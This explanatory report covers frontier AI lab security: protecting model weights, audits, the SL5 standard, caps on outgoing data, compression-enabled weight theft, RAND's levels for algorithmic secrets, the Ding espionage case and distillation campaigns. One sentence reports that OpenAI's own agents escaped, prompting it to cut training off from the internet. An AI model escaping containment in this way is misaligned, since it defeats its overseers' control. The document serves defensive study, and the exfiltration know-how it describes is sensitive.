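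Those inquiries concerned what the labs' agents had done to others, but Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House select committee on China, asked about theft from the labs. On 30 September he wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). Alexandra Alper of Reuters, in *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*, reported that he wanted data on every known attempt by China or another hostile party to gain illegal access to their model weights, and an account of their defences. He warned that a Chinese theft of an advanced model could wipe out America's lead in AI with a single click, and that a theft by a hostile non-state group could endanger all of humanity.

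The companies did not immediately respond to Alper's request for comment, and none of the five appears to have published an answer to Khanna by December 2026. Khanna's party was in the minority on the committee, so he could not force them to reply. They may have answered privately, since publishing details about attempted thefts could help future attackers.

Even full answers would be hard to compare, because a lab can report only the attempts it noticed. A company with good monitoring might list hundreds while a careless one truthfully reported none. Khanna's question about defences could produce more useful information, provided the companies said which attackers each defence had stopped in a test.

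### What an independent audit would have to measure

An auditor would first need a list of every copy of the weights, at the lab and at its cloud partners, and of every person, account and AI agent that can access a copy. This list would replace the guesses in the ASL-3 dispute, which ranged from about 50 people to 3,000. The auditor would also need the right to inspect the partners' records. Habryka doubted that Anthropic could see its partners' security cameras or get trustworthy logs of who had physically reached the machines that run Claude.

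Labs could next measure how well their defences hold up against an attacker of a stated strength, using RAND's attacker classes. For SL3, a lab could hire about ten professionals for several months, with a budget of up to $1 million, to try to steal a dummy file as large as the real weights. Some should start with an ordinary employee's access and others with that of a technician at a cloud company, because an attack that begins outside the network is a poor test of the defences against insiders.

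A test at SL4 might need 100 specialists for a year and cost $10 million, which a leading lab could afford. At SL5, no private team could imitate an attacker with $1 billion and techniques unknown to the public, so an auditor could only check whether the lab had built what RAND recommends, such as a completely isolated network, and ask government specialists to look for weaknesses.

A successful attack would prove that at least one route was open, but a failed one would be much weaker evidence that the lab was secure. If an attacker has a 20 per cent chance of success each time, 14 independent attempts will all fail about 4 per cent of the time. A lab would therefore have to withstand about 14 attempts before an auditor could say with 95 per cent confidence that the chance of success was below 20 per cent. At SL4 budgets, 14 attempts could cost $140 million. They would also not be fully independent,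 because testers learn from one another and the lab repairs whatever they find. An auditor would have to combine a few such attacks with direct checks of individual controls.

The audit should also measure how well the security team detects theft, since this matters most when interpreting the lack of known thefts. Testers could stage thefts without warning the team, then record how many it noticed and how long it took. If the team caught nine out of ten, a year without an alarm would be fairly good evidence that attackers of similar skill had stolen nothing, but it would be almost no evidence if the team caught only one in ten.

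A lab could publish its audit results without describing any route into its systems. Readers would need to know the date of the audit, which sites and suppliers it covered, what class of attacker the testers imitated and whether they got the file out. The auditor would have to repeat the test after major changes, such as moving models to a new cloud partner or giving AI agents new access to the lab's systems, because the earlier results would no longer apply.

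## Whether security against top states can be built by 2030

Even a good audit would only measure how far a lab was from SL5. To get there, the lab also needs to know what to build and how early to start. The most detailed public plan comes from the SL5 Task Force, which wants to make SL5 an option for labs. Its first draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, March 2026), concentrates on measures that a lab has to begin years ahead, involving things like buildings and chips. It leaves most ordinary controls for later versions, which is close to the triage that Hobbhahn had called for.

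The draft thanks people who run security at the labs, including Jason Clinton of Anthropic, who defended the company's cloud arrangements against Habryka, and Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer. It notes that an acknowledgement does not necessarily mean endorsement, and nothing in it commits either company to build anything. Their involvement suggests the authors heard from people who know what a lab's staff will tolerate.

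Thiergart and colleagues designed for a lab close to fully automating AI research. They expect such a lab to gain more from using its best model internally than from selling access to it, and much of the design depends on that expectation.

### What a lab would have to build

The design starts with a network that has no connection to the internet or any other outside system. Researchers use it from protected rooms, which can be in different cities. Encrypted lines link the sites. Each line passes through two encryption devices from different manufacturers, so a flaw in one does not expose the traffic.

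This network contains the weight enclaves, groups of machines that hold the protected models. The lab trains, runs and fine-tunes those models only inside an enclave. Every program must pass tests and carry the lab's cryptographic signature before it can run there, so researchers can't try out code interactively. Experiments designed by a model run in a confined space elsewhere on the isolated network.

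Hardware at the edge of each enclave caps the amount of data that can leave. Thiergart and colleagues rely on this cap to limit a theft that every other measure has failed to stop or detect. The cap also makes training harder. Each enclave has to fit in a single facility, and anything too large for the cap must travel between enclaves on encrypted drives. A lab that wanted to split a training run between distant sites might have to carry drives back and forth every day, or might be unable to split the run at all. The lab therefore has to consider SL5 when it chooses sites for its data centres, years before it trains the model.

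The buildings would follow ICD 705, the American government's directive for rooms where intelligence staff handle their most sensitive material. Walls, floor and ceiling form an unbroken shell, normally without windows. Shielding keeps radio signals in, and special power equipment stops spies from getting information through the electricity supply. Racks that hold protected models need their own shielding, which must cut a signal's power by 100 decibels, a factor of ten billion.

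Every air duct and cable has to pass through the shell without leaving a gap, which is awkward in a data centre that needs enormous amounts of power and cooling. All this is much easier to include in a new design than to add to a finished building. But Thiergart and colleagues have not yet settled whether the racks need the full 100 decibels, or whether an enclave needs its own rack, room or building, so a company that broke ground in 2026 would have had to guess.

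Chips are harder still, because a lab that buys them depends on its supplier's design schedule. In an ordinary AI server, a host computer feeds data to the accelerator, the chip that does the heavy calculation. An intruder who controls the host may be able to read the data the accelerator is processing. Thiergart and colleagues want the accelerator to protect data from the host. Data would arrive encrypted, and the chip would block the host's access to its memory before decrypting anything. It would encrypt the results before restoring access. The chip would also encrypt its traffic with neighbouring chips, refuse to run unsigned code and resist physical tampering.

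Current products do only part of this. Memory protection on Nvidia's Blackwell chips depends on the host's processor, and makers of commercial chips do not claim that their products resist physical attacks. Ascend-CC, a research design from 2024, does not require trusting the host's processor, so removing that dependence seems feasible. But chipmakers have to build in such features before they send a design to the factory, so a lab that asks for them when the chips go on sale will have to wait for a later generation.

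The draft also sorts every job at the lab into five sensitivity levels. All staff fill in a disclosure form modelled on the American government's form for security clearances. At the upper levels, investigators interview employees and their references, and staff report their travel and foreign contacts. Only people at the highest level may enter the protected rooms without an escort, and two of them must be present at all times.

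Taken literally, the escort rule would affect almost everyone who works on the isolated network, since they can reach it only from those rooms. A lab with 1,000 researchers would have to find escorts for most of them or clear them at the highest level, which the draft reserves for custodians of the weights. Either the escort rule or the limit on clearances will probably have to change before a lab could work this way.

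The lab would also keep an inventory of its suppliers, pass its security requirements down to their subcontractors, test a sample of new chips before accepting a delivery, and X-ray critical parts for signs of tampering. It would hold each file of outside data in a separate area until automatic screening had cleared it. No screening method can yet reliably detect data that a skilled attacker has prepared to corrupt a model, and Thiergart and colleagues say a full solution needs a research breakthrough. RAND had left measures that required novel research off its own SL5 list. This gap in screening matters more for sabotage than for theft, because the cap on outgoing data would still limit how much of its weights a corrupted model could send out.

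### Where a lab may need the government

Vetting is the clearest example of security work that a company can't fully do alone. It can check public records and call references, but it can't search intelligence files for a candidate's links to a foreign service. Thiergart and colleagues list classified contracts, information-sharing arrangements and new legal powers as ways around this. They are also unsure how far California and Illinois law would let an employer monitor its staff.

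Ordinary government clearances would not solve the problem. Task Force co-lead Lisa Thiergart said in her 2025 talk *Security* that the process was too slow for AI companies. She also thought the labs could not replace their many technical staff who are not American citizens, and she wanted a new system that would let them qualify. The government would have to help create it, and nobody has built one that clears people as fast as labs hire.

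Other help would be useful but not essential. The National Security Agency certifies encryption devices to a higher standard than the one in the draft, but only government bodies and their contractors can get them. A Pentagon programme for chips from trusted factories has the same restriction. Independent inspectors would also help. In the draft, a lab's own security chief certifies its buildings, and Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether that gives any meaningful assurance.

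*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reports similar needs, based on more than 20 experts from industry, government and civil society who ranked possible projects by importance. Confidential computing came fourth, partnerships between labs and government sixth, and a tamper-proof hardware module for weights eighth. Some of the authors work for Irregular, which sells security testing to labs, and the paper discloses that Irregular could profit from such partnerships. This calls for some caution about the partnerships' ranking, but less about that of the two hardware projects. All three projects were still listed as work to be done two years after RAND had called for better hardware protection.

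### Working through the calendar

The Task Force wants labs to have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to be able to reach it within six months of deciding to. A lab would therefore need to have the shielded buildings, chips and vetted staff in place before it decided.

OpenAI's target for an automated AI researcher is March 2028. To have SL5 running by 1 March, the company would have to decide to adopt it by the start of September 2027, with everything ready by then, four months before the Task Force's window opens. If the option became available on 1 January 2028 and OpenAI took it up that day, SL5 would start on 1 July, four months late. If the option became available at the end of 2029, SL5 would start in mid-2030, about 28 months late.

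The gap is wider if AI can automate the work of large research teams in early 2027, the earliest date Anthropic gives. On the same assumptions, SL5 would be reached about a year and a half later at best and more than three years later at worst.

The companies may well miss their own dates. If OpenAI's automated researcher arrived two years late, in March 2030, SL5 could be ready first unless the option to switch to it came in the last few months of 2029. But according to the SL5 Task Force's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, SL5 will probably come after automated AI research on the default path, and the switch would take three to six months. Even a three-month switch that began on 1 January 2028 would end on 1 April, just after OpenAI's target.

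Nobody has tried such a switch at a frontier lab, and Anthropic's small isolated environments test only part of it. *Implications of the AI Security Gap* predicted a flood of requests for exceptions, which a lab could limit by having some teams work under the new rules well before the rest.

RAND's estimate implies a similar date or a later one. According to SecurityWeek, a trade news site, RAND suggested in 2024 that the necessary measures could take five years to put in place. These included hardware that decrypts weights for use but never releases them in decrypted form, and separate, isolated networks for training and research. If the work had begun at once, five years from mid-2024 would end in mid-2029, within the range implied by the Task Force's aim. But much of the work had barely started in 2026, and five years from the March 2026 draft ends in March 2031.

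A determined company might need less than the five years the work "could take", but chips may limit how much time it can save. If a chipmaker needed two years from a lab's request to the first delivery, a request made in March 2026 would produce chips in March 2028, and they would still need to be installed and tested. The two-year figure is an assumption, since the draft says only that adding such security features to chips takes years.

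Thiergart said in May 2025 that the effort was probably about three years late but could still succeed. She thought most frontier labs were then finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3. A limited version of SL5 still seems possible by 2030. It would protect a few models at one site, using guards and shielding to make up for weaknesses in the chips. For the full version, labs needed to order buildings and chips around 2026, and none appears to have announced doing so.

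### A forecast of twelve months

*Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario, gives a much shorter estimate. It follows a fictional American lab and its Chinese rival to the end of 2027. It rates the security of weights and algorithmic secrets on separate scales, both based on RAND's levels. A lab reaches a given level for weights if it has a 95 per cent chance of stopping an attacker of the matching class from stealing them in under two months.

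This definition is more precise than RAND's, which gives no probabilities. It also covers a much shorter period, since a top-priority operation can last for years. If a state keeps trying for two years and each two-month period carries an independent 5 per cent risk of theft, the lab's chance of keeping the weights is 0.95 to the 12th power, or about 54 per cent. A lab that only just met Dean's level 5 would therefore fall short of the 80 to 90 per cent chance over two years that the LessWrong commenter asked for.

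Dean put the leading American start-ups at level 2 in December 2024. He assumed that about 1,000 employees at such a company could interact with the weights in their daily research, which made insiders very hard to guard against. He thought Google might already be at level 3. He expected the start-ups to reach level 3 in 2026, mainly by restricting the fast internet connections out of their data centres, because he thought a lead in AI research would by then be valuable enough to justify the trouble.

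In the scenario, China steals the leading American model in early 2027 anyway. The American government finds out within a month and makes the lab's security a top priority, but raising it from level 3 to level 5 takes about 12 months. China reaches level 5 a few months sooner because it has already gathered its researchers and computers in one isolated zone, while American data centres are far apart.

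Dean chose the 12 months after polling about ten security professionals, not by working from an engineering plan. He asked how likely the government was, after discovering such a theft, to intervene urgently and raise security to SL5 within six months. They put the chance at about 33 per cent, and he settled on 12 months instead. The scenario also gives the defenders AI systems with superhuman hacking skills, which is far more help than Shlegeris expected from AI. But if Thiergart and colleagues are right about how long it takes to design and manufacture a new chip, a year is still too short. The forecast is therefore more believable for a lab that had its buildings and chips ready before the theft.

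Dean also used a larger poll, from a workshop on AI security in Berkeley in November 2024. Of the 30 participants, 27 answered:

| Statement | Agree | Neutral | Disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| A state will most likely steal a frontier model's weights from an American company before 2030 | 21 | 4 | 2 |
| No AI company will achieve SL5 for its weights unless the law requires or strongly encourages it and the American government helps | 17 | 5 | 5 |
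| If AI security became the government's top defence priority, with over $100 billion, SL5 for a whole frontier project would take less than six months | 6 | 6 | 15 |

The answers show that these professionals expected theft and doubted that companies would reach SL5 alone. They are weaker evidence about the profession as a whole, because people who attend a workshop on AI security are probably more worried about it than their colleagues. Even if the sample were random, 21 out of 27 would be compatible with a true share of about 60 to 90 per cent.

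The wording causes problems too. The second statement combines legal pressure with government help, so someone who thought labs needed only one of them might not know how to answer. The 15 people who disagreed with the third expected the work to take at least six months, but they may have been thinking of one year or ten.

Dean took several other numbers from the smaller poll, held online in January 2025. Its participants gave a 41.5 per cent chance that a cluster the size of Stargate, OpenAI's giant data-centre project, would meet SL5 before 2028. They gave a 47 per cent chance that the American government would learn within a month if a state stole a frontier model in 2027. Dean raised both figures because his scenario assumed faster AI progress and a more involved government than the participants might have had in mind. That is reasonable within the scenario, but the participants thought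 its outcome at each step was slightly less likely than not.

Dean's predictions for 2026 had mixed results. He expected the leading start-ups to reach level 3 by the end of that year. Anthropic claimed ASL-3 security in May 2025, when Dean thought companies had little incentive to improve, but its claim exempted many of the insiders whom level 3 is meant to stop. By November 2026 OpenAI had cut frontier training off from the live internet, which is close to the step Dean considered most important. He had expected labs to tighten security to protect a lead over China, but OpenAI was responding to the escape of its own agents. Without an independent test, outsiders can't say whether either company has reached level 3.

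Dean also predicted that China would start combining its AI companies into one national project around the middle of 2026. Later that year, companies such as Moonshot AI were still developing their own models, and anyone could download GLM-5.3. This does not look like a single guarded project. The theft that drives the rest of the scenario was predicted for early 2027.

### How much data a lab can let out

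A lab can estimate how much protection a cap on outgoing data would give without relying on forecasts. It sets the cap by dividing the size of the weights by the minimum time a full copy should take to leave over the network. For a 2-terabyte file and a period of 60 days, roughly Dean's two months, the cap is about 386 kilobytes a second. If the hardware keeps the total outflow below that rate, nobody can get the whole file out over the network in less than 60 days, even if the lab never notices the intruder. The cap doesn't stop someone from carrying the weights out on a drive, so a lab still needs guards and locked rooms.

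The calculation assumes that the weights leave at full size, but a thief could compress them first. Most earlier work on compression aimed at models that run efficiently while compressed, and reached about fourfold. A thief can accept a file that needs a lot of repair before it works. In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (January 2026), Brown, Rivera and colleagues reported 16-fold compression of a small open model with 1.5 billion parameters. After further training on about 0.01 per cent as much text as the original training used, the model's score on a broad knowledge test was only 1.6 per cent lower than the original's.

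If a frontier model's weights can be compressed 16-fold, which is uncertain, the cap has to fall by the same factor, from 386 to about 24 kilobytes a second. The figure of 16 is slightly high, since the paper reports going from 16 bits per parameter to 1.15, or about 14-fold. Many labs also store models at 8 bits or fewer, and Dean's estimates of model size assume 8. Compressing from 8 bits to 1.15 would shrink the weights only about sevenfold, and the cap for a 2-terabyte file would then be about 55 kilobytes a second.

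Larger models could be harder to protect. Brown and colleagues suggest that a 70-billion-parameter model might shrink 160-fold, because its compressed numbers stayed unusually close to the originals. They did not show that such a model would still work after repair. They tested the repair on a 7-billion-parameter model compressed only about tenfold. A cautious lab would plan for 16-fold compression and run its own tests on the model it needs to protect.

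Sixty days is also a lenient assumption, since a state can wait for years. The table shows how the cap changes with the period and the size of the file. Dean expected the leading model to take up about 8 terabytes by the end of 2026. The last column estimates how many people the capped connection could serve with text. It allows six bytes per word and follows Brown and colleagues in assuming that an average user receives ten pages, or 5,000 words, a day.

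| Size of weights | Compression | Time for a full copy | Highest safe outflow | Text users served |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 TB | None | 60 days | 386 KB a second | 1.1 million |
| 2 TB | 16-fold | 60 days | 24 KB a second | 69,000 |
| 8 TB | 16-fold | 60 days | 96 KB a second | 278,000 |
| 2 TB | None | Two years | 32 KB a second | 91,000 |
| 2 TB | 16-fold | Two years | 2 KB a second | 5,700 |

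The most popular chatbots have hundreds of millions of users. A lab could serve several times the number of people in the table if it compressed the text, but fewer if most of them logged on at the same hours. Speech would use up the allowance far sooner. Half an hour a day for each user, at a modest 16 kilobits a second, comes to 3.6 megabytes, so a lab capped at 24 kilobytes a second could serve fewer than 600 people. Opening more data centres would not help, because copies of the same model would have to share one allowance. RAND's experts may have disagreed so sharply about output limits because a limit that hardly affects a small research group could close down a public service.

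The cap is much less of a burden for automated research. If 10,000 copies of a model worked inside an enclave with a limit of 24 kilobytes a second, each could send out about 35,000 words a day, far more than a human researcher writes. Even with 100,000 copies, each could send out about 3,500 words, enough for a plan and a summary of results. The models would have to reason inside the enclave and send out only conclusions, as Thiergart and colleagues propose. They warn that the cap works only if the weights are much larger than the outputs that need to leave, and every improvement in compression reduces that margin.

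Brown and colleagues also looked for defences within the model and favoured a forensic watermark, a hidden pattern in the weights that lets a developer recognise its own model after a theft. The watermark is cheap and fairly robust. It might deter a company that wanted to sell a stolen model openly, but it would do much less to deter an intelligence service that kept the model to itself.

The draft standard allows no connection between the isolated network and the outside world, so a lab can't sell access to a model it keeps only on that network. The lab could keep its strongest model inside and sell a weaker one, which fits the expectation that internal research will be worth more than sales. If it also ran its strongest model on ordinary servers for customers, a thief could steal that copy without breaching the isolated network.

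RAND hoped to avoid this choice by exempting models in public use from complete isolation and protecting them with new hardware modules. In 2026, experts still counted those modules among future projects. Thiergart said in *Security* that it was an open question whether a lab could keep serving a model at all at SL5. Until someone builds such hardware, a lab is much more likely to reach SL5 for a model it keeps to itself than for one it sells.

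## Algorithmic secrets and distillation

A lab could keep its best model's weights on an isolated network and still lose much of what makes the model valuable. A rival could learn from the lab's researchers how they trained the model. Customers could also collect answers from the weaker models the lab sells and use them to train a competing model.

A lab that does well on RAND's 2024 security levels for model weights may therefore still leak its methods. In July 2026, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues published a separate RAND scale for algorithmic secrets, with insight security levels ISL1 to ISL5 based on the same five attacker classes. They described what would probably stop each class and left labs to decide which secrets deserve the effort.

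### Why secrets are harder to guard than weights

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite research finding that, from 2012 to 2023, better methods halved the computing needed for a given level of language model performance about every eight months. On that trend, a secret that halves a lab's computing needs would give a rival about eight months of ordinary progress, unless the rival discovers it independently first.

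A thief usually needs chips to benefit from a stolen method, which partly reassured Brundage. But methods applied after pretraining often need little compute. A small team could use one to improve a model that anyone can download, so a thief's shortage of chips would not always protect the lab.

The most valuable secrets are not necessarily the hardest to steal. A complete training system may run to tens of thousands of lines of code, but someone could have learned the central idea of the transformer, the network design behind most current language models, from one overheard phone call. A lab can keep weights on a few servers, but an idea that its engineers need for their work will also be in their notes, messages, slides and memories.

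Some secrets also become visible once a product is on sale. Competitors could see from the first reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, that the approach was worth copying. But a subtle training trick may not be detectable from the product.

### Forty-four ways to steal an idea

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted 20 experts. Ten attended a two-day workshop in San Francisco in May 2025 and ten took part remotely. The experts judged whether each kind of attack was feasible for each attacker class and whether defences could limit it. The researchers converted these yes-or-no answers into five-point scores and looked for cases where the attackers' abilities exceeded the proposed defences. They also interviewed eight experts at length and asked people at the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, to comment on a draft.

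The result was a list of 44 attack vectors, in the nine categories RAND had used for weights. Thirty-eight came from the earlier report, some with changes, and six were new. Spies can watch or listen from outside a building, plant recording devices inside it, or read a screen over someone's shoulder. They can draw secrets out of a researcher in an apparently innocent conversation, a technique called elicitation, or approach someone who has left the company. They can poison a model's training data so that the model later copies secrets to a less secure place.

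Most of these methods would be useless for copying terabytes of weights, but they work well for capturing a few sentences. In 2004, Australian intelligence agents posed as aid workers renovating government offices in East Timor and planted listening devices in the cabinet room during negotiations over an oil treaty. At a lab, the equivalent would be a microphone in the room where researchers discuss which experiments worked.

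The experts worried most about people, because researchers like to discuss their work and may not recognise which details are secret. The experts also thought even amateurs could exploit exposed passwords, badly configured systems, former employees and tampered open-source software, because these attacks depend mainly on the defender's mistakes.

A lab's own AI tools can leak secrets too. A coding assistant with access to all of a company's code may suggest lines from a project that its user isn't allowed to see. An attacker who takes over one junior employee's account can then use the assistant to search for other teams' work.

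### What each insight level adds

The insight levels are cumulative and build on the levels for weights, because someone who has a model's weights can work out some of the methods behind it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues still accept that a lab might reasonably choose SL4 for its weights and only ISL2 for its secrets. This choice resembles Brundage's proposal to protect the weights and little else, and it has the same weakness against a state with plenty of chips.

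The table gives a small selection of what each level adds.

| Level | Attacker it is meant to stop | How the lab divides its secrets | Other new measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISL1 | Amateurs | No formal division | Intrusion detection; private copies of AI models for internal tests |
| ISL2 | Professional opportunists | Teams share sensitive work only with those who need it | Encrypted devices; exit procedures for departing staff; protection for whistleblowers |
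| ISL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Named compartments, each with its own access list and confidentiality agreement | Software that looks for unusual behaviour by staff; no personal devices or removable drives for AI research |
| ISL4 | Standard state operations | Encryption and operating systems enforce the boundaries | Soundproof and radio-shielded rooms; travel rules; reporting of relationships |
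| ISL5 | Top-priority state operations | Nobody works in more than one of the top compartments | Vetted staff; no remote work; living quarters on site |

The main principle is compartmentalisation, which means dividing secrets among separate groups of people and systems so that nobody has them all. At ISL2, this amounts to little more than staff being discreet. At ISL4, even an administrator with full control of one compartment's computers can't open files in another. At ISL5, the compartments also buy their equipment through separate channels, because a state may have compromised one supplier but not all of them.

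A spy who gets a job at a lab that compartmentalizes its research should learn about only one area. This limits the damage but doesn't prevent it, because a single compact idea may be valuable enough to justify the whole operation. Compartments also hinder the lab's own researchers, who often make progress by combining ideas from different areas. Someone working on training data might be unable to ask a colleague how a new network design uses that data.

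ISL4 would also require employees to report certain relationships, follow strict rules on foreign travel and submit publications for review. They could work remotely only from approved, fixed locations, and guards would screen them as they left secure areas. The lab would require employees to take holidays and rotate between jobs, since someone who takes over a spy's job may discover the spying. It might also give different groups different pieces of false information, so that it could trace a leak to its source.

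At ISL5, researchers could discuss the most sensitive work only in approved places, and might have to live there. Managers could not make exceptions, even if an important system had failed. As with SL5, labs would probably need government help and years of preparation. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect protecting algorithmic secrets to conflict with productivity more than protecting weights does, because a lab has to restrict conversations and documents as well as access to a file.

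The experts agreed on the basic measures of ISL1 and ISL2, the importance of compartments and the danger from insiders. They disagreed about physical security. Some with a conventional cybersecurity background doubted that shielded rooms and soundproofing were worth the money, while most of those from the intelligence community thought them essential against states. The intelligence specialists probably know more about how often states use such methods, but they may also be used to working for employers that accept costs a company would not.

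The experts also argued over measures that would slow research. Supporters of strict security generally accepted that it would be expensive, and opponents that the threat was real, but they disagreed over whether protecting the secrets was worth the disruption. Only one of the 20 took part as an AI researcher, so the exercise is better evidence of how spies might get in than of how much keeping them out would slow research.

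Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say that most frontier developers "might already be implementing" the lower-level measures, but they did not assess any lab. Dean was less optimistic in April 2025, when he thought a $5,000 bribe to an office cleaner might be enough to steal important secrets. That is within the $10,000 budget of an OC2 attacker, so a lab with this weakness would not be at ISL2.

### How many compromised employees to expect

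In the half of his forecast on secrets, Dean tried to measure how much information a lab can safely lose. He ranked a month's sensitive information by usefulness and took the most important 10 kilobytes. A lab reaches a given security level if it has a 95 per cent chance of stopping the attacker matched to that level from getting more than 1 kilobyte of those 10. At six bytes a word, 1 kilobyte is about 170 words, or one long paragraph.

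Dean compared this with about 2 terabytes for a model's weights and said that stealing secrets takes around a million times less bandwidth, though the ratio between his figures is two billion. A limit on outgoing data that delayed the theft of the weights by 60 days would delay the theft of the paragraph by only a fraction of a second, so the most useful safeguard for weights does almost nothing to protect secrets.

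The number of people who know the secrets matters far more. Dean estimated that about 1,000 employees of the leading American company had broad access to them and could probably reproduce some from memory. He expected that number to reach about 2,000 in 2026. In his scenario, it then falls to 200 during 2027 and to 100 by the end of that year, as AI takes over research and the company dismisses staff or restricts what they know.

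Dean assumed that 0.5 per cent of these people were compromised at first, leaking information to China as spies or under coercion. He assumed the rate would peak at 1 per cent in 2026. Multiplying the rate by the number of people gives the expected number of compromised staff. If each person's risk is independent, the same two figures also give the chance that at least one person is compromised.

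| People with access | Expected number compromised at 0.5% | Expected number compromised at 1% | Chance of at least one at 0.5% | Chance of at least one at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5 | 10 | 99% | Over 99.9% |
| 200 | 1 | 2 | 63% | 87% |
| 100 | 0.5 | 1 | 39% | 63% |

Reducing the staff from 1,000 to 100 greatly lowers the risk but still leaves it substantial. If one compromised person is enough to leak the paragraph, a lab with a compromise rate of 0.5 per cent could trust only about ten people with it and still meet Dean's 95 per cent standard. To trust 100, it would have to cut the rate to about one in 2,000.

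In Dean's scenario, the last spy loses access when the lab cuts the number of people with access from 200 to 100. The lab then spends three to six months moving researchers and isolating networks, while superhuman AI systems do much of the surveillance. It reaches level 5 security for its secrets in 2028. This is possible, but the table shows it would take some luck or much better vetting.

The 0.5 per cent comes from the Manhattan Project. Dean considered it roughly consistent with the number of spies among the project's 1,000 most important staff, but this is a single wartime project, and the count includes only spies who were later identified. Dean also used polls from security workshops, which suggested that even a heavily scrutinised group of 200 might include a spy, but these are informed opinion rather than a measurement of today's labs. The true rate could be several times higher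 or lower, and the expected numbers would change in proportion.

The people who remain after a cut aren't a random sample either. A lab would try to keep those it trusted most, but a foreign intelligence service would concentrate on them because they knew the most.

Automated research could make secrets easier to protect. If AI systems developed new methods inside an isolated enclave, and few people needed to understand the details, many new secrets would exist mainly as files in that enclave. Guarding them would then be more like guarding model weights. Labs have not reached that stage, and hundreds of people still know the methods being developed on the way to it.

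### The Google engineer who copied files for a year

The best-documented theft of AI secrets needed little technical skill. Linwei Ding joined Google in 2019 as a software engineer with legitimate access to confidential information about its data centres. According to trial evidence reported in San Jose Inside's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage*, he uploaded more than 2,000 pages to his personal Google Cloud account between about May 2022 and April 2023. In December 2023, less than two weeks before he resigned, he downloaded the stolen material to his own computer.

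Accounts of the number of files differ. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* reports that the 2025 indictment alleged more than 1,000 unique confidential files, while Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* reports that prosecutors cited more than 500 at trial. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment Charges Chinese National in Relation to Alleged Plan* describes seven categories of trade secrets.

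While still working at Google, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of a young Chinese company and then founded his own, Zhisuan. A document he circulated in November 2023 mentioned experience with Google's computing platform and said "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". Prosecutors said that while Ding was in China promoting the company, an intern used Ding's identification card to make it look as if he were at the office.

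In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on all 14 counts, seven of economic espionage and seven of theft of trade secrets, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that on 20 August Judge Vince Chhabria overturned the espionage convictions because prosecutors had not proved that Ding knew or intended, when he took the files, that he would benefit the Chinese government. The seven trade-secret convictions stood.

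On 1 September the judge sentenced Ding to 12 months less a day in prison, above the recommended range of zero to six months. Ding is appealing (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*). In October the United States sanctioned five Chinese entities connected with him (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*).

The case is good evidence that one insider can take large amounts of confidential material over many months. Ding still had his job and his access more than seven months after the last upload described at trial. ISL3 includes several measures that might have caught him sooner, such as software that blocks the transfer of sensitive files. His lawyers argued that many Google employees and contractors could see much of what he took, according to Infobae's *Condenan a un exingeniero de Google por robar secretos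 comerciales* (2026). The jury was not persuaded, but such wide access would give a security team more reason for concern.

The Ding case is weaker evidence of what the critics fear most. No court has found that Ding worked for a state. The secrets concerned Google's AI chips, its networking equipment and the software that makes thousands of chips work together, not the recipe for training a particular model. RAND's definition of algorithmic insights excludes computing hardware but includes software methods that make training or running models more efficient. Ding's lawyers said there was no evidence that anyone had used the material commercially.

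### Copying a model through its answers

A competitor can use distillation to learn from a lab's model as a customer, without the risks of espionage. In distillation, a developer sends many questions to a strong model, records the answers and trains another model to produce similar ones. If the answers include the strong model's reasoning, the other model can learn to imitate that too. Many companies use distillation legitimately, for example to make a smaller and cheaper version of their own model, but American labs object when competitors distill their models without permission.

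In September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI) of industrial-scale distillation. The agencies said the companies had used millions of requests to extract billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. They called distillation the core of the companies' development strategy and thought the Chinese government probably knew about it, which is a weaker claim than saying the government directed it.

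The agencies described how the companies evaded controls. They bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams. They sent requests through resellers known as "transfer stations", which hid the country of origin, and switched automatically to another route when a lab blocked one. They also checked the quality of the answers in case a lab was deliberately making them worse.

Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) reports that by mid-2026 Z.AI had taken billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to improve its models' reasoning. According to the agencies, Moonshot AI used a significant amount of data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3.

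American labs had made similar accusations earlier in the year. Anthropic's figures from February were 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts (Uren, 2026, *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*). That is an average of roughly 670 exchanges per account, which a busy legitimate customer could make within a couple of months. OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek had harvested ChatGPT's answers, and Google reported campaigns of more than 100,000 prompts aimed at copying Gemini's reasoning, according to Fox News.

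China rejects the charge. Its foreign ministry called a similar accusation in an April White House memo "slander", according to 4o4-ai, a website that summarised an Ars Technica report.

The labs' accusations and the agencies' findings support each other, but they aren't fully independent, since the agencies may have relied partly on the labs' records. At least one detail in the advisory is also hard to reconcile with the release dates. The agencies list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, months after R1 first appeared. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, but they did not say so. This doesn't undermine the general charge, but it is a reason for caution about which models DeepSeek used to train which of its own.

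### What a distilled copy contains

Through distillation, a model can learn to copy another model's behaviour, such as how it writes code, works through a legal problem or uses software tools. It learns mainly about the subjects its developer asked the original model about. The developer doesn't get the original's weights, its training data or its makers' methods, and has to start with a reasonably capable model of its own.

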